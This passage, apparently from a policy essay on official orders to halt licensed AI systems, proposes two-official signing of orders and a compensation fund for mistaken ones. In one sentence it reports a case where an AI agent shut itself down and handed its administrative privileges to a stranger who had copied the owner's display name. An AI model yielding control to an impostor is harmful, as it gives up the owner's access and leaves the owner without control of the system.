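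The issuer's staff must also be able to verify that an order is real. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An employee at a licensing office could be fooled in a similar way by a message that appeared to come from a cabinet secretary. Requiring two officials to sign each order with their own keys would make this kind of fraud much harder and leave a record of who was responsible.

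Even so, some orders will be mistaken. The issuer could replace the running time owners lost from their licenses, but not the lost income, the interrupted research or the customers who went elsewhere. A compensation fund, paid for by a small charge on each license, would cover part of that loss. It would also make officials a little more willing to admit an error, since owners would have less reason to sue.
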